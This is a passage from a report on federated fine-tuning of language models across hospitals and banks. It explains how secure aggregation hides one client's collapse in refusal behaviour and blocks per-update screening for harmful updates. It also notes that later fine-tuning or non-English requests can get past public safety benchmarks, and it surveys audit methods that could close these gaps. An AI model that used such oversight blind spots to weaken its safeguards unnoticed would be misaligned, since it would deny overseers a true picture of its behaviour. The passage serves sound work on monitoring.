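The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the right sum. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that in a typical protocol, clients first round their values to whole numbers and then calculate modulo a large prime, with negligible effect on the model's performance. The server's computation grows with the square of the number of clients. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes a system for phones, gives a practical limit of hundreds of users per group, so ten hospitals would be well within it.

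The same protection hides a single client's failure. Suppose ten clients test their own versions and send their compliance scores through secure aggregation, and nine score 0.95 while one scores 0.55. The server receives only the mean, 0.91, just as it would if all ten had scored 0.91. If the server weighted the scores by data size and the failing client held 1% of the records, the mean would be 0.946.

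Without secure aggregation, the server could rebuild each client's copy of the model from its update and test it. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates. It also disables the ordinary forms of Multi-Krum and the update classifiers from the experiments on refusals, because they inspect updates one by one. A consortium may therefore have to choose between hiding updates from the server and screening them for harm.

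### What public prompts miss

The server can still test the joint model under secure aggregation, because it uses the sum of the clients' updates to produce the next version. It can run AdvBench and XSTest after any round, neither of which requires client data.

Such tests are weak evidence about versions that clients personalize afterwards. The single-trainer experiments showed that further training on harmless instructions can be enough to weaken refusals. If a bank trained a joint model this way after it had passed every test, whoever runs the server would not know.

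Public prompts also leave out private domains. They cover bombs and hacking, but don't test whether an assistant would disclose one patient's results to another or approve a dangerous dose written in a ward's own shorthand. AdvBench is in English, so a model could refuse all of its requests and still answer the same requests in Basque.

In simulations, researchers can score every client separately. *FedMentor* (2025), a study of models for mental health, reports toxicity and the share of safe responses for each client as well as overall. But a response counts as safe if its toxicity score is below a fixed threshold, so politely worded dangerous advice could pass. The federated evaluation also leaves out the highest toxicity score, which would have shown how toxic the worst response was.

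### Projects with language models

No published report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a language model that several institutions fine-tuned together, put into use and tested for refusals. The closest project is at an early stage. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) is funding four centers in 2026 to combine LoRA adapters for MedGemma, an open medical model, according to its web page *Federated Learning*. NCI's *Federated Foundational Models* calls the consortium FLAIMME and lists Wake Forest University, the Medical University of South Carolina, UT Health Houston and the Moffitt Cancer Center as members. The centers want to match patients to clinical trials and predict how patients will respond to treatment.

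According to its program, NCI's *Foundation Models for Cancer Workshop*, held in March 2026, would include early findings on whether a model can tell interventional trials from observational ones. Telling them apart is much easier than deciding whether a patient qualifies for a trial. The program mentions baseline accuracy but no comparison with local or pooled training. NCI is also developing model cards, standard descriptions of the network's models. It lists data formats, privacy protocols and performance metrics among their contents, but not refusals or instruction following.

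The Cancer AI Alliance links Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects at the alliance. In one, centers will jointly train a model to predict which patients need early radiation to protect their bones. Each center will use about 70% of its data for training and the rest for testing. The model was still under development. In another project, a language model called DataVoyager writes code to analyze data on about 30,000 lung cancer patients. Researchers will do the same analyses themselves to check whether the model carries out requests correctly. However, this project adapts an existing tool, and Fred Hutch does not describe joint fine-tuning.

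Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes a team that is fine-tuning a language model on structured health records to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results. Refusals would matter if the hospital later used the same model to answer questions from staff, though they may seem irrelevant to such a narrow tool.

### Completed projects with other models

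Institutions have also jointly trained models other than language models. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* reports that five drug companies, including AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb, fine-tuned OpenFold3 on their private data in under ten weeks. OpenFold3 predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. The project shows that competitors can complete joint fine-tuning, but it can't show how this affects instruction following or refusals, because OpenFold3 doesn't respond to instructions or requests.

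The two banking projects tested fraud detection, and neither fine-tuned a language model. Swift (2025) worked with 13 financial institutions, some of which used federated learning to find anomalous transactions. Fintech News Singapore reports that the trial doubled the institutions' ability to detect fraud, but the model was trained on synthetic data from ten million test transactions. J.P. Morgan describes a similar proof of concept in which institutions trained models locally and shared encrypted updates.

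### Simulations that resemble practice

Simulations allow better comparisons. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated existing collections of clinical notes as separate hospitals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model to find medical terms in the notes and identify how the terms relate. In a test with two sites, the joint Llama model reached an F1 score of 0.850 for finding terms in one collection, compared with 0.345 before fine-tuning and 0.856 after training on pooled data. With three sites, the largest reported gap to pooled training was 0.037.

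The comparison with single hospitals is harder to interpret. For relations between terms, the joint model scored 0.860 and the single-site baseline 0.648. The baseline averages the scores of models trained at each site, including one trained without notes from the test hospital. The test hospital's own model could have scored 0.85 and the other hospital's 0.446, which would also average 0.648. The large gain therefore doesn't rule out negative transfer.

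Li and colleagues also annotated 291 sentences from four patients at Yale New Haven Health to simulate a new site with little data. They measured extraction accuracy, computing requirements, scalability and privacy, but not refusals or general instruction following, although their starting model was trained to follow instructions. Sherpa.ai's *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* is also a simulation, using public datasets of closed questions.

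There is much more evidence on accuracy outside language models. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 160 articles on decentralized training in healthcare. Centralized training beat decentralized training in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on a model's cutoff between yes and no, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on measures of how well a model ranks cases. Decentralized models beat local ones in 83% of comparisons on accuracy. A consortium can therefore use thousands of comparisons to estimate how much accuracy it will gain, but hardly any from practice to estimate how far refusals will fall.

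### Checking without sharing data

Silent failures are hidden from the server but not from a hospital, which holds its own version of the model and can read every answer. The hospital can therefore test refusals without special technology. It is harder to share the result with the other members without revealing the hospital's records.

One option is federated evaluation, which Garcia-Dias and colleagues built into FLIP, a platform for medical research. The platform sends a model to each site, which tests it on local data without training it and returns only the scores. Each site can see what kind of job it has been sent before the job runs. They used this on a real network of sites in the UK and Thailand, with synthetic X-rays, to compare a chest X-ray model before and after fine-tuning.

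A consortium could adapt this to language models by having each client keep private prompts in its own language and score the answers locally. The server would then receive the 0.55 and the identity of the client that sent it, but not which requests the model had answered. The local tests can also go wrong. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that a preprocessing mistake once fed their model sideways X-rays, which lowered every score without raising an error. *The HALO Model* proposes similar checks across hospitals for data drift and unfairness to subgroups.

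If clients don't want to reveal individual scores, they can send a histogram through secure aggregation. *Private Aggregation from Fewer Anonymous Messages* (2019) notes that the method can add up summaries of data as well as model updates. Each client would send a 1 for the range that contains its score and a 0 for every other range. In the earlier example, the server would learn that nine clients scored above 0.9 and one scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but not which client had the low score. It could then ask all ten to check their models before using them. A histogram requires sending very little data compared with a model, and is far more informative than the mean.

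Both methods rely on clients to report honestly. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside trusted hardware, which isolates a computation and can prove what it ran. Others could verify a client's result without seeing the model or the test data. They would have to trust the hardware's maker and have some assurance that the client uses the model it tested.

Encryption can allow an outside auditor to check individual actions during use without reading them. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI agents that use online tools. The operator converts a proposed action into a suitable form and encrypts it, the auditor computes a safety score from the encrypted version, and the operator decides whether to proceed. The system's F1 score was 0.840 on 1,252 test cases, and encryption changed none of the decisions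 measured. The system could warn a member hospital about a risky action, but the other members would learn about the problem only if the hospital told them.
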